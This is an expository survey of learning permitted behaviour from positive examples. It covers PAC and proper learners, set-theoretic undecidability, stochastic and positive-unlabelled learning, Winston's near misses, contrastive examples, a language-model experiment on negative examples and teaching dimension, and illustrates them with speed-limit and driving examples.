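Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, write that "almost no interesting classes" are learnable from positive examples, and they cite half-planes as one class that is not. Boxes are a useful exception, but half-planes and their counterparts in higher dimensions represent one of the most common ways to classify, which is to compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. Lee and colleagues show that these classes become learnable from positive examples under an assumption about the distribution.

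### When the learner may never accept anything forbidden

The earliest results concerned learners that must never accept a forbidden item, as in Valiant's 1984 definition. Valiant's learner could also ask questions. In 1987, Balas Natarajan studied learners that had only positive examples and had to output a member of the class. Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, and Jyrki Kivinen (1995) studied learners that could output any set.

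Recent accounts disagree about whether these later authors kept the ban on false positives. Lee and colleagues say Geréb-Graus, Shvaytser and Kivinen dropped it, while Ben-David and colleagues list Shvaytser's and Kivinen's results among those that keep it. If the learner can output any set, the ban doesn't affect which classes are learnable. The learner that outputs the closure never produces false positives, so the same condition on intersections applies with or without the ban.

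### Learners whose output must belong to the class

Requiring a learner to be proper, meaning that it must output a hypothesis from the class, can make a learnable class unlearnable from positive examples alone. This never happens when the learner also gets negative examples.

Suppose action 0 is permitted, and so is exactly one of actions 1 and 2. The two hypotheses are {0, 1} and {0, 2}. After seeing only action 0, an improper learner can safely output {0}, but a proper learner has to choose one of the two hypotheses. If the target is {0, 1} and the items that turn up are half 0 and half 2, its positive examples will all be 0, and if it chooses {0, 2}, it will be wrong half the time. A learner that chooses by tossing a coin still makes the wrong choice with probability one half, however many examples it has.

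Random choice can work when there are more hypotheses to choose from. Suppose action 1 is permitted, and so is exactly one other action out of infinitely many. If the learner has seen only action 1, it can guess the other permitted action at random from a long list. The guess may well be a forbidden action, but it is unlikely to be any particular one. A list of 2,048 candidates is long enough for 5 percent error with 95 percent confidence, and the learner can pick one with eleven coin flips.

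In June 2026 Ben-David and colleagues proved that this idea explains exactly when a proper learner exists. The class must have finite VC dimension and a property that they call uniform exterior separability. For any small fraction η, there must be a fixed list length such that every sample has a list of that length with two features:

- every hypothesis on the list contains the whole sample
- no item outside the closure belongs to more than a fraction η of the hypotheses on the list

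The learner picks a hypothesis from the list at random. Every forbidden item lies outside the closure, so the learner accepts each one with probability at most η. On average, the forbidden items it accepts therefore make up at most η of all items drawn. The finite VC dimension limits how many permitted items it rejects.

Having infinitely many hypotheses isn't enough for proper PAC learning if they overlap too much. In one such class, every hypothesis contains 1, 2 and all the numbers from some starting point upwards. On any finite list of these hypotheses, every number above the highest starting point belongs to all of them. If the learner has seen only 1 and 2, there is no list on which large numbers belong to only a few hypotheses, so this class has no proper PAC learner.

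A random choice from such a list is much less safe than the closure, because the final rule may permit an action the learner has no evidence for. The error is small on average because the distribution is fixed before the learner chooses. But someone who reads the rule first can look for the unsupported action and use it.

### Learning without coin flips

For some classes, learning from positive examples requires a randomized learner. In the example with action 1 and one other, a deterministic learner that has seen a thousand examples, all of them action 1, always gives the same answer, say {1, 7}. If the target is {1, 8} and the items that turn up are half 1 and half 7, this learner is always wrong on half of them. With both positive and negative examples, a deterministic learner can learn every class that a randomized one can.

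In other classes, including the one that refutes Natarajan's conjecture, the learner can get its randomness from the examples. In that class, the permitted actions are either 1 alone, 2 alone, or both 1 and 2 with exactly one other action. The class isn't closed under intersection, because {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} overlap in {1, 2}, which isn't in the class, so the conjecture implied that no proper learner could succeed.

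But a randomized learner that has seen many 1s and 2s and nothing else can add a third action at random. It may miss the third action that is permitted, but that action is probably rare, since it didn't appear in the sample. A deterministic learner can use the number of 1s in the sample to choose the third action. If it has seen 10,000 examples, 5,013 of them 1s, it outputs {1, 2, 5013}. When 1 and 2 are equally common, no single count has a probability above about 0.8 percent, so the learner rarely adds any particular wrong action.

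If nearly all the examples are 2s, the number of 1s varies too little for this to work. The learner then outputs {2}, leaving out action 1 even though it has seen that action permitted. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no deterministic proper learner can learn this class if its output always contains its whole sample. With both labels, by contrast, every learner whose output fits its sample learns every class of finite VC dimension.

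### A class that the standard axioms can't settle

The June result left open which classes a deterministic proper learner can learn. In November 2026 Ben-David and colleagues proved that for one class, the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, imply neither that such a learner exists nor that it doesn't. These axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). The best-known statement with this status is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In 2017 a different group that included Ben-David had found the first learning problem that ZFC doesn't settle.

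The class is built from two kinds of item, the members of a very large set A and the markers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Each hypothesis contains either a single item or the whole of A together with one marker. A learner that has seen several different members of A but no marker knows that the target is A with some marker, but not which one. The closure of the sample is A, which isn't in the class. A randomized learner can pick a marker at random from a long list, but a deterministic learner has to pick one using accidental features of the sample.

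If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, the learner can do this by assigning every member of A a different point on the number line. It goes through the rational numbers in a fixed order, stops at the first one with enough examples on each side, and counts the examples below that number. The rational number and the count together determine the marker. Because the count varies by chance, no marker comes up often.

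If A is vastly larger, no such method works. The proof uses a theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado, which the language model GPT-6-Pro suggested to the researchers. For a fixed number of examples, n, the researchers colour every set of n members of A according to the learner's output on it. If A is large enough, then by the theorem it has an infinite subset in which all sets of n members have the same colour. When the examples come from a large finite part of that subset, the learner almost always gives the same output. If that output is A with b₇, the target can be A with b₈, and b₇ can make up half of everything that turns up. If the output is instead a single item, it leaves out nearly everything that is permitted.

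For the undecidable class, A has size ℵ_ω (aleph-omega), the smallest size larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. The ZFC axioms don't settle whether the set of real numbers is larger than A. In some mathematical universes that satisfy them, it is, and the number-line method works. In others, A is so much larger than the set of real numbers that every deterministic proper learner fails. The items and hypotheses can be the same in both kinds of universe, but the first kind contains learning rules that the second lacks.

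So nothing quite like the VC dimension can characterize deterministic proper learning in general. Three items and eight hypotheses are enough to show that a class has a VC dimension of at least 3. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no measure with this kind of finite evidence is correct for every class.

Sets this large are far removed from practice. The smallest set on which ZFC guarantees a failure of this kind is larger than the set of real numbers, the set of all sets of real numbers, and anything reached by repeating that step finitely many times. Every action or situation that a computer can represent corresponds to a finite string of bits, and there are only as many such strings as whole numbers. On all domains smaller than ℵ_ω, ZFC proves that a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability, and the closure of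 each single item that some hypothesis permits is itself in the class.

The number of examples is a more practical concern. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound for these learners that grows as 1/(εδ)³. When ε and δ are both 5 percent, that factor alone is 64 million, although the best possible number is unknown and may be far smaller.

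## Assumptions about the data source that replace negative examples

The impossibility results so far assume a worst-case source of examples. Gold's adversary chooses the order of the examples, and under the distributions that make PAC learners fail, a forbidden action could be anywhere. A learner can do much better if it knows certain things about the source, but not all such knowledge helps.

### Random examples with known probabilities

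*A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969) replaced Gold's text with random sentences. Each hypothesis is a probabilistic grammar, which determines which sentences are possible and how often each occurs. The learner has a prior over an infinite list of grammars and always guesses the most probable one given the sentences so far.

The learner can find the grammar with the highest product of prior and likelihood without checking the whole list. It first finds a grammar that generates every sentence seen, and multiplies that grammar's prior by its likelihood. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so any grammar with a prior below this product will have a lower product itself. Only finitely many grammars have a prior at least this high, so the learner only has to check those.

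One of Horning's examples has ten strings of a's and b's, with 32 letters in total. The simplest grammar generates every possible string, so it corresponds to "everything is permitted". A more complicated grammar generates only strings with an even number of a's. Its prior probability is 256 times smaller, but it has three options at each letter instead of four, so it gives the sample a probability about 10,000 times higher. Its posterior probability is therefore about 40 times that of the simplest grammar.

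Horning proved that, with enough sentences, the right grammar almost certainly becomes more probable than any given rival that predicts different frequencies, by whatever factor we choose. A badly chosen prior only delays this, as long as it gives the right grammar a nonzero probability. The proof also assumes that the sentences are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which Horning called "the really strong condition".

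Because the probabilities no longer have to be equal, the same method also handles "no limit", which the size principle couldn't. Suppose drivers with no limit would choose speed 1 half the time, speed 2 a quarter of the time, speed 3 an eighth and so on, and a limit just cuts off the higher speeds. Each example at or below 4 then favours a limit of 4 over "no limit" by 16 to 15, and 100 such examples favour it by more than 600 to 1.

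### Why randomness alone doesn't help

Unlike Gold's learner, Horning's receives random examples and knows how often each one should occur under each hypothesis. Dana Angluin considered these two advantages separately in a 1988 report. Mehrotra and colleagues recount that if the distribution can be anything that covers the target, random examples allow a learner to identify exactly the same classes as Gold's adversarial texts do.

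To see why, suppose a learner is inferring a speed limit from a driver who always drives at 1. The learner must eventually guess that the limit is 1, and suppose it almost certainly does so by the thousandth example. Now suppose the driver sometimes goes at 2, but so rarely that the first thousand examples will probably all be 1s. The learner will still probably guess 1 at that point, but it must later switch to 2, say by the millionth example. Speed 3 can then be added so rarely that the first million examples will probably miss it, and so on for every higher speed. The resulting distribution includes every speed, so the right answer is "no limit". But the learner probably guesses 1 after a thousand examples and 2 after a million, and it never settles. Making the higher speeds very rare therefore has the same effect as withholding them, as Gold's adversary did.

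The result changes if the learner has a list of possible distributions and a program that can approximate their probabilities. Heinz (2010), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, presents Angluin's result for such distributions as the strongest in a line of results that began with Horning's. The learner can guess the first distribution on the list that matches the observed frequencies, within a margin that shrinks as examples accumulate. Every wrong distribution gives some item the wrong probability, so it eventually fails to match the observed frequencies.

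This is identification by enumeration again, with frequencies in place of an informant's labels. The hypothesis "no limit" is consistent with any set of permitted speeds. But if it also predicts that one speed in ten will be above 60, and none ever is, the learner can reject it.

A learner need not know the full distribution. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) requires only a way to compute a lower bound on how often each string would occur in each language that contains it. If speed 61 would make up at least one example in a thousand whenever it was permitted, then its absence from enough examples is evidence that it is not permitted, and the learner knows roughly how many examples are enough. If the distribution could be arbitrary, no number of examples would be enough.

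### Learning by simplicity

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal Learning’ of Natural Language*, assumed only that some computer program, which may make random choices, produces the text. The draws need not be independent. Their ideal learner predicts each symbol by combining the predictions of all programs, giving a program K bits long a weight of about 2^−K, so shorter programs count for more.

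This learner overgeneralizes when it gives some probability to a continuation that the source would never produce. Doing so leaves less probability for what actually comes next, which lowers the learner's probability for the whole text relative to the true program's. But the true program is part of the mixture, so the learner's probability can never fall below 2^−K times the true program's. So over an endless text, the expected total probability that the learner gives to impossible continuations is at most about 0.69 × K. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this limit is about 693, so the average per symbol goes to zero as the text grows.

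No computer can do this calculation exactly, because it involves every possible program. A more important restriction for safety is that the bound applies only to texts that the source itself produces. Suppose a car predicts what a careful driver would do next and then does it. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that careful drivers never get into, and the bound doesn't cover its predictions there.

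### How quickly the learner gets it right

Identification in the limit has no deadline, but with random examples we can ask how fast the probability of a wrong guess falls. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study this question using universal rates. A learner has an exponential rate if, after n examples, its probability of being wrong is at most

- C · e^(−cn)

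where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. For every class that satisfies Angluin's tell-tale condition, some learner comes as close to an exponential rate as we like. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove fully exponential rates for finite classes, for classes of finite sets, and for learners that get negative examples as well. A class that fails Angluin's condition has no rate at all, because no learner identifies it.

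Exponential convergence can still be very slow if the constant in the exponent is small. Suppose the speed limit is either 60 or 70, and the learner guesses 60 until it sees a higher speed. If the limit is 70 and one lawful driver in ten goes above 60, the probability that the learner is wrong after n examples is 0.9^n, which is about 0.5 percent after 50 examples. If only one lawful driver in a million goes above 60, the error probability still falls exponentially, but the learner needs millions of examples to reach the same level. A learner that has seen only speeds up to 60 has no way to determine which case applies.

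### Unlabelled examples as a background

In PAC learning, a learner that doesn't know the probabilities can use a second sample instead. Suppose it has examples of lawful driving and an unlabelled recording of all traffic, lawful and unlawful. Behaviour that is common in the recording but missing from the lawful examples is probably forbidden. Researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples.

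A simple method is to choose, among the hypotheses that contain every positive example, the one that contains the fewest unlabelled examples. It works even for the class of hypotheses that each forbid exactly one of infinitely many actions, which no PAC learner can learn from positive examples alone. Suppose the forbidden action makes up half of all actions taken, and the rest are spread thinly over a million permitted actions. In 20 unlabelled examples, the forbidden action appears about ten times, and hardly any other action appears twice. The hypothesis that forbids it therefore contains about ten of the unlabelled examples, while every other hypothesis contains nearly all of them.

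As Lee and colleagues recount, François Denis proved in 1998 that every class that is PAC learnable from positive and negative examples is also PAC learnable from positive and unlabelled examples, provided that the class contains the target. Denis reduced the problem to learning with wrong labels. If the learner treats every unlabelled example as negative, it mislabels the positive ones but never the negative ones. If lawful traffic is the positive class and makes up 70 percent of all traffic, then with equal numbers of positive and unlabelled examples, about 41 percent of the lawful examples get the wrong label. Most are still labelled correctly, so the true rule still fits best.

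Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, ask how many examples of each kind the learner needs. For error ε, confidence 1 − δ and VC dimension d (at least 2), the number of positive examples must be at least of the order of

- (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

however many unlabelled ones there are. For unlabelled examples they prove a similar bound, with d replaced by what they call the claw number. This is the largest number h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of items where any h of them could be the only forbidden ones. It is 1 if exactly one action is forbidden and 5 if exactly five are. For speed limits it is 0, because a limit that forbids 45 also forbids 60. The claw number is at least 1 exactly when positive examples alone are not enough for PAC learning.

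The case of a single forbidden action illustrates the reason for the unlabelled bound. Until that action appears among the unlabelled examples, the learner can't distinguish it from the many other actions it has never seen, and more positive examples won't help. The rarer the action is, the more unlabelled examples it takes for the action to appear.

### A reference sample that only roughly matches

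These results require the unlabelled examples to come from the same distribution on which the learner will be judged, and this is often unrealistic. In research on disease genes, the positive examples come from specialized studies, but the unlabelled ones may come from a list of all known genes. Lee and colleagues therefore allow a reference distribution D that differs from the true distribution D*. They require only that, for every set of items S,

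- D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q)

for known constants σ, which is at most 1, and q, which is at least 1. This is the smoothness assumption. If D is an equal mixture of the true distribution and something irrelevant, it holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. A set that makes up 1 percent of the reference sample can then make up at most 2 percent of what really happens. The reference may contain plenty of things that never happen, but anything that does happen must have some weight in it.

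Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension, including half-planes, becomes learnable. When q = 1 and the other constants are fixed, learning requires on the order of VC/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For general q and σ, the ε² becomes (εσ)^(2q).

Picking any hypothesis that fits the positive examples fails again here, because "everything is permitted" fits. Picking the fitting hypothesis that contains the fewest reference examples can fail too. One of Lee and colleagues' examples can be restated using a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The rule forbids being more than 1 metre from the centre on one side, either left or right, and allows any position on the other side. All the positive examples lie within 1 metre of the centre, and the reference sample covers 2 metres on each side. Both possible rules fit the positive examples and contain three quarters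 of the reference sample, so this criterion cannot choose between them.

The true distribution might reach 2 metres on the left and only 1 on the right, with the left edge forbidden, or the other way round. Both cases produce the same positive examples. If the learner forbids the wrong edge, it misclassifies a third of all examples. It can avoid this only by forbidding both edges, but no hypothesis in the class does that, so a proper learner can't succeed.

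Lee and colleagues' procedure finds such combinations automatically:

1. Among the hypotheses that contain every positive example, choose the one that contains the fewest reference examples.
2. Discard the reference examples that it excludes.
3. Repeat with the remaining reference examples, for (1/(σε))^q rounds in total, and then permit only what every chosen hypothesis permits.

In the lane example, the first round excludes one edge and the second excludes the other.

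An example shows why this works in general. With σ = 1/2, q = 1 and a target error of about 10 percent, there are 20 rounds. No round discards more than the one before it, because the earlier round could have chosen the same hypothesis and discarded at least as much. The last round therefore discards at most 5 percent of the reference sample. The true rule was also available in that round, so it can't exclude more of what was left than the chosen hypothesis did. This means at most 5 percent of the reference sample is forbidden but still accepted. By the smoothness assumption, such items make up at most about 10 percent of what really happens.

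The procedure also has to avoid rejecting too many permitted items. Each chosen hypothesis contains all the positive examples, so it probably leaves out very little, but the losses add up over about 1/ε rounds. To keep the total below ε, each loss must stay below about ε², which gives the bound of VC/ε². Whether ε² is necessary when q = 1 is an open question. Lee and colleagues need only the order of VC/ε if the true frequency of every set of items is also at least some fixed fraction of its frequency in the reference. This condition fails if the reference gives any weight to items that never occur.

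A learner that outputs the closure applies every hypothesis that fits, and for half-planes the resulting shape can be too complicated to learn from any fixed number of examples. This procedure applies only enough hypotheses to exclude what the reference sample contains, so it loses the closure's guarantee of never accepting anything forbidden.

If one of several possible reference samples is suitable but which one is unknown, the learner can run the method on each and permit only what all the results permit. An unsuitable sample then can't add many false positives.

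### Applying these assumptions to demonstrations

Demonstrators choose what to show, so their actions are not typical of all permitted behaviour. Mansouri and Ben-David measure the mismatch with a ratio r. Every relevant kind of permitted behaviour must appear among the positive examples at least r times as often as it does among permitted behaviour in general. The number of positive examples needed grows as 1/r. If demonstrators brake hard a twentieth as often as a deployed car would need to, the learner may need 20 times as many demonstrations. If they never brake hard, r is zero and there is no guarantee.

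Extra demonstrations can also do harm. Suppose some of them come from a test track, where 150 is safe, but nobody in ordinary traffic drives that fast. A learner that has to fit every demonstration will set the limit at 150 or more and permit 90 on ordinary roads. To avoid this, Mansouri and Ben-David drop positive examples from regions where no unlabelled examples fall. Their method needs a clear gap between permitted and forbidden behaviour, and the number of unlabelled examples it requires can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. They prove that without such a gap, even 680,000 positive and unlabelled examples combined are too few for one class of VC dimension 1, if there are a trillion possible situations and the learner must reach 5 percent error with 95 percent confidence.

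The learner must also be able to observe what makes an action unsafe. Suppose a car's sensors give the same reading at a junction whether or not a cyclist is approaching, and the learner doesn't know whether going ahead is safe 90 percent of the time or 10 percent. All the positive and unlabelled examples show that same reading, so the learner can't tell the two possibilities apart. Whichever answer it gives will be wrong 90 percent of the time under one of them, where the opposite answer would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. Mansouri and Ben-David use this argument to show that unlabelled data can't fully make up for missing labels when no rule in the class is perfect, unless the learner knows what share of all cases is positive.

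The background sample may also lack the unsafe behaviour that the rule should forbid. If a company records only its own careful drivers, its unlabelled data contain no unsafe behaviour to contrast with the demonstrations. Recordings of public traffic would include speeding and running red lights, but perhaps nobody reversing along a motorway. The smoothness assumption then implies that the deployed car will never do this either. If the car might, the assumption is false, and the learned rule may permit it.

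The company could add simulated random manoeuvres to the reference sample without labelling them or knowing which ones are dangerous. But if this dilutes the sample so that only 1 percent of it resembles what the deployed car will encounter, σ may be as low as 0.01, and with q = 1 the bound on the number of examples is 10,000 times what it would be with a perfect match. The positive examples must also still be typical of permitted behaviour in deployment, which simulation doesn't ensure.

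The smoothness assumption is hardest to satisfy when a system searches for the best action its learned rule allows. The theorem treats the true distribution as fixed, but this system's behaviour depends on the rule. Suppose the rule wrongly permits a set of actions that makes up one ten-thousandth of the reference sample, and the system finds one of them profitable and always chooses it. All of the system's actions then fall in that set. With q = 1, the assumption can hold only if σ is at most 0.0001, which multiplies the bound on the number of examples by at least 100 million.

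## Near misses: negative examples that differ in one respect

A learner that gets labelled negative examples can do without such assumptions about its source, but some negative examples are worth far more than others. When items have many features, the most useful negative examples are usually those that differ from the positive ones in just one respect. Patrick Winston built a learning program around such examples and called them near misses. (In everyday talk about safety, a near miss is an accident that almost happened, which is a different idea.)

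### Learning what an arch is

Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (published in 1975), describes a program that learns about structures made of toy blocks. The program turns each scene into a network of blocks and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". Its first example is an arch, with two upright blocks and a third lying across them. The network for this arch becomes the program's model, but it doesn't show which features matter.

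The program then compares each new scene with the model and changes the model to account for the difference. Winston, in *Learning*, an MIT lecture from 2010, goes through the steps:

1. The teacher shows the same blocks with nothing holding up the top one, and says that this isn't an arch. The support relations are missing, so the program changes "supports" to "must support".
2. The teacher pushes the uprights together and says that this isn't an arch either. The new network contains "touches" relations that the model lacks, so the program adds "must not touch".
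3. The teacher paints the top block red and says that this is an arch. The top block in the model was white, so the program now allows red or white.
4. The teacher replaces the top block with a wedge and says that this is still an arch. The program finds the smallest category it knows that includes both bricks and wedges, and allows anything in that category.

If a near miss lacks a relation that the model has, the learner can therefore infer that the relation is necessary. If it has a relation that the model lacks, the learner can infer that the relation is forbidden. Winston points out that positive examples always make the model more general, while near misses always make it more specific.

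Step 1 goes slightly beyond the evidence. The near miss lost both support relations, so it shows only that an arch needs at least one of them. The program treats the two losses as a single difference and requires both relations, which happens to be right for arches.

### Why several differences are a problem

A positive example can differ from the model in any number of ways, because the program can relax the model wherever the two differ. Negative examples are harder to use. Porter's *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (1983) explains that any of several differences might be the reason the example is not an instance of the concept, and that there may be several ways to tighten a single relation. Winston's program therefore accepts a negative example only if it differs from the current model in one feature.

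Version spaces make it possible to count what each kind of example contributes. The candidate elimination algorithm tracks two boundaries, the most specific hypotheses that fit the data and the most general ones. Positive examples raise the specific boundary by removing conditions, and negative examples lower the general boundary by adding them. Similarly, a University of Edinburgh version of Winston's program keeps a lower and an upper description of an arch and requests more arches and near misses until the two descriptions coincide.

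The first four days below are Mitchell's (1997) examples of days when Aldo did or didn't enjoy his water sport. The last three are invented near misses. The final column shows how many hypotheses would remain if the learner saw only the positive days.

| Day | Positive? | Most specific hypothesis | Most general hypotheses | Hypotheses left | Left without negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sunny, warm, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | Yes | All six conditions | Every day | 64 | 64 |
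| 2. Like day 1, but high humidity | Yes | All but humidity | Every day | 32 | 32 |
| 3. Like day 2, but rainy, cold, changing forecast | No | Unchanged | Sunny; warm; steady forecast | 28 | 32 |
| 4. Like day 2, but cool water, changing forecast | Yes | Sunny, warm, strong wind | Sunny; warm | 6 | 8 |
| 5. Like day 4, but rainy | No | Unchanged | Sunny | 4 | 8 |
| 6. Like day 4, but cold | No | Unchanged | Sunny and warm | 2 | 8 |
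| 7. Like day 4, but light wind | No | Unchanged | Sunny, warm, strong wind | 1 | 8 |

Day 3 differs from the most specific hypothesis in three conditions, so it rules out only the 4 of the 32 hypotheses that ignore all three. In general, if a negative example differs in j of the conditions still in the most specific hypothesis, it rules out 1/2^j of the hypotheses that fit the positive examples. A near miss rules out half, while a negative example with ten differences rules out fewer than one in a thousand.

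With only the positive days, the learner would still have eight hypotheses, including "every day". The three near misses alone would reduce these eight to one, so day 3 is unnecessary.

Later examples can make a negative example with several differences more useful. Suppose that after day 4 Aldo enjoyed a sunny, cold, windy day. Warmth would then be irrelevant, so day 3 would show that sunshine is necessary. Candidate elimination can make this inference because it keeps every possible explanation of day 3. Winston's program keeps one model at a time, so it would have to guess an explanation and backtrack if it was wrong.

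Keeping every explanation can take a lot of memory and computation. If ten negative examples each fail two conditions of the most specific hypothesis, and no two examples fail the same condition, there are 2^10, or 1,024, most general hypotheses. With ten near misses there would be only one, because each near miss fails a single condition.

### What the teacher and the description must supply

Whether something is a near miss depends on what the learner already believes. A rainy day with high humidity that is otherwise like day 1 differs in two conditions from the hypothesis of a learner that has seen only day 1. After day 2 it differs in only one, because humidity is no longer part of the hypothesis. A teacher providing near misses therefore has to know the learner's current model. Winston accepts this and argues that human teachers also need to know what their students already understand.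 Examples in the wrong order could mislead the program so badly that it had to back up or start again.

Records of unsafe behaviour seldom come from a teacher who picks negative examples that differ from a positive one in a single respect. A crash may have happened at night, in the rain, at high speed and on worn tyres, and the record alone doesn't show which of these mattered. An engineer with a simulator could change these conditions one at a time, but would first have to decide which ones to test.

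The relevant difference must also appear in the learner's description of the examples. Winston's networks leave out the height of the blocks and what they are made of, so the program couldn't learn that a glass top makes a structure unsafe. The program also has no concept of a hole, so it learns that the uprights mustn't touch, but not that an arch needs a gap for something to pass through.

### Contrasts chosen by a known rule

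Recent theory replaces the attentive teacher with a fixed rule. In the main model of *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the learner picks an item and receives its label and the nearest item with the opposite label. If a learner trying to find a speed limit asks about 30, it learns that 30 is permitted and that the nearest forbidden speed is 61, so the limit must be 60. With only yes-or-no answers, finding a limit between 1 and 100 could take seven questions.

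The delivery vans' permitted speeds and loads form a box, which the learner can identify with two questions. It asks about the slowest speed with the lightest load, and about the fastest speed with the heaviest load. If both are forbidden, the nearest permitted combinations are two opposite corners of the box.

These savings depend on the learner knowing how the contrast was chosen. If it knew only that 30 was permitted and 61 forbidden, the limit could be anything from 30 to 60. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such knowledge is often unrealistic, but it is available in some kinds of automatic programming, where a checker can return the smallest input on which a proposed program fails. The learner can then reject every program that would have failed on a smaller input.

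The measure of distance must also suit the concept. Suppose a machine may start only when certain of its 20 safety checks are complete, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner asks about the state in which no check is complete and receives the nearest permitted state. Exactly the necessary checks are complete in that state, so the learner needs one question instead of 20. If the machine also has a switch that reverses every label, the nearest state with the opposite label can always be the same state with the switch flipped. The learner then needs 20 questions again, because that answer reveals nothing about the checks.

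This switch is artificial, but exceptions to exceptions cause similar problems. In an ordered list of rules, the first rule that applies determines the verdict. With 20 on-off features, the learner never needs more than two questions if the verdict changes at most once down the list. If it may change twice, as in "permit if the override is on, otherwise forbid if there is a fault, otherwise permit", Mansouri and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least 262,143 questions in the worst case. In the hard cases, the nearest opposite example differs only in a feature like the override, whose effect the learner already knows.

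*Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (2026) addresses the concern that perfect contrasts make learning unrealistically easy. Its learner receives a perturbed version of the perfect contrast, and the perturbation is smaller for items closer to the boundary.

### Pairs that don't show which item is positive

A contrast carries less information if the learner knows that two items have different labels but not which one is positive. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* studies learners that receive an endless sequence of such pairs, in which every positive item eventually appears. If the target is either the odd numbers or the even numbers, the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, ... fit both hypotheses, so no learner can tell from them which is right, though a single positive example would be enough.

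When all the data are correct, these pairs are strictly weaker than a text. Every class that a learner can identify from them satisfies Angluin's tell-tale condition, but if neither of two hypotheses in the class contains the other, the two must also share at least one item and together cover every item.

The class in which exactly one of infinitely many actions is forbidden meets this requirement. If action 7 is forbidden, every pair contains it, so the pairs {7, 3} and {7, 12} identify it. From {7, 3} alone, the learner can infer that every action except 3 and 7 is permitted.

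For this class, learning from pairs also tolerates errors that would make a text useless. One wrong entry in a text could list action 7 as permitted. The text would then contain every action and fit every hypothesis in the class equally well. Only wrong pairs omit action 7, so the learner can count how many pairs omit each action and guess the action with the lowest count. This works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner doesn't know the number.

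Pairs don't protect every class in this way. With speed limits, a single wrong pair can make a limit of 59 indistinguishable from a limit of 60, because the two rules disagree about only one speed. If errors never stop, however rare they become, any two hypotheses can fit the same sequence of pairs.

### Near misses for a language model

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested Winston's idea on language models. Their main experiment used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and multiple-choice grade-school science questions. They trained one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong answers, so they could vary the number of positive and negative examples separately. To answer a new question, the combined system chose the option whose log-likelihood under the first copy most exceeded its log-likelihood under the second.

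The original model answered 60 percent of the 1,172 test questions correctly. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66 percent, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81 percent. Most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of positive examples added less than one on average. The results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the original model. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved from 52 to 55 percent with training on correct answers, and to 73 percent when the copy trained on wrong answers was added.

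They also compared three kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is table salt, the near miss was another option for the same question, such as "salt water". An irrelevant answer came from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from another test. Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70 percent.

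The likelihoods may explain why near misses helped. Training the first copy on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training the second copy on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, even though this training included no correct answers. Subtracting the second copy's score therefore penalized the mistakes that the first copy tended to make.

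A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for the test questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had this knowledge and that the negative examples helped bring it out. The scoring method may explain part of the gain, since subtracting a second score can cancel the advantage that common phrases have over rare ones. That might be why unrelated answers helped at all, but it wouldn't explain why near misses helped more. The experiment tested only how well the two-copy system chose between given answers, because the system can't easily write its own.

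## How many negative examples a helpful teacher must show

Winston's teacher has to know the program's current hypothesis to choose a near miss. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, considered a teacher who knows only that the learner will never pick a hypothesis that contradicts the examples. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano developed the same idea independently at about the same time.

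### The teaching dimension

A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. Any learner that eliminates hypotheses will then arrive at the concept, whatever its method. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples that the hardest concept requires:

- teaching dimension of C = the largest value, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

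Teaching a speed limit of 60 takes two examples. The teacher shows that 60 is permitted, which rules out every lower limit, and that 61 is forbidden, which rules out every higher limit and "no limit". But "no limit" has no finite teaching set, so a class that includes it has an infinite teaching dimension. If cars couldn't go faster than 300, the single example "300 is permitted" would be enough to teach "no limit".

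Suppose the delivery vans may travel at speeds of 40 to 80 and carry loads of 200 to 900 kg, all in whole numbers. The permitted combinations form a box. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples, 40 with 200 kg and 80 with 900 kg, so the box must be at least this large. Four negative examples then show that it is no larger: 39 with 200 kg, 40 with 199 kg, 81 with 900 kg and 80 with 901 kg.

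To teach a box in d dimensions, the teacher needs two positive examples and 2d negative ones, one for each side. Fewer negative examples aren't enough because, for each side, some larger box extends one unit further on that side only, and no single negative example can rule out two of these larger boxes. With ten measurements, the teacher needs 20 negative examples. A side at the edge of the possible range, such as a load of zero, doesn't need one.

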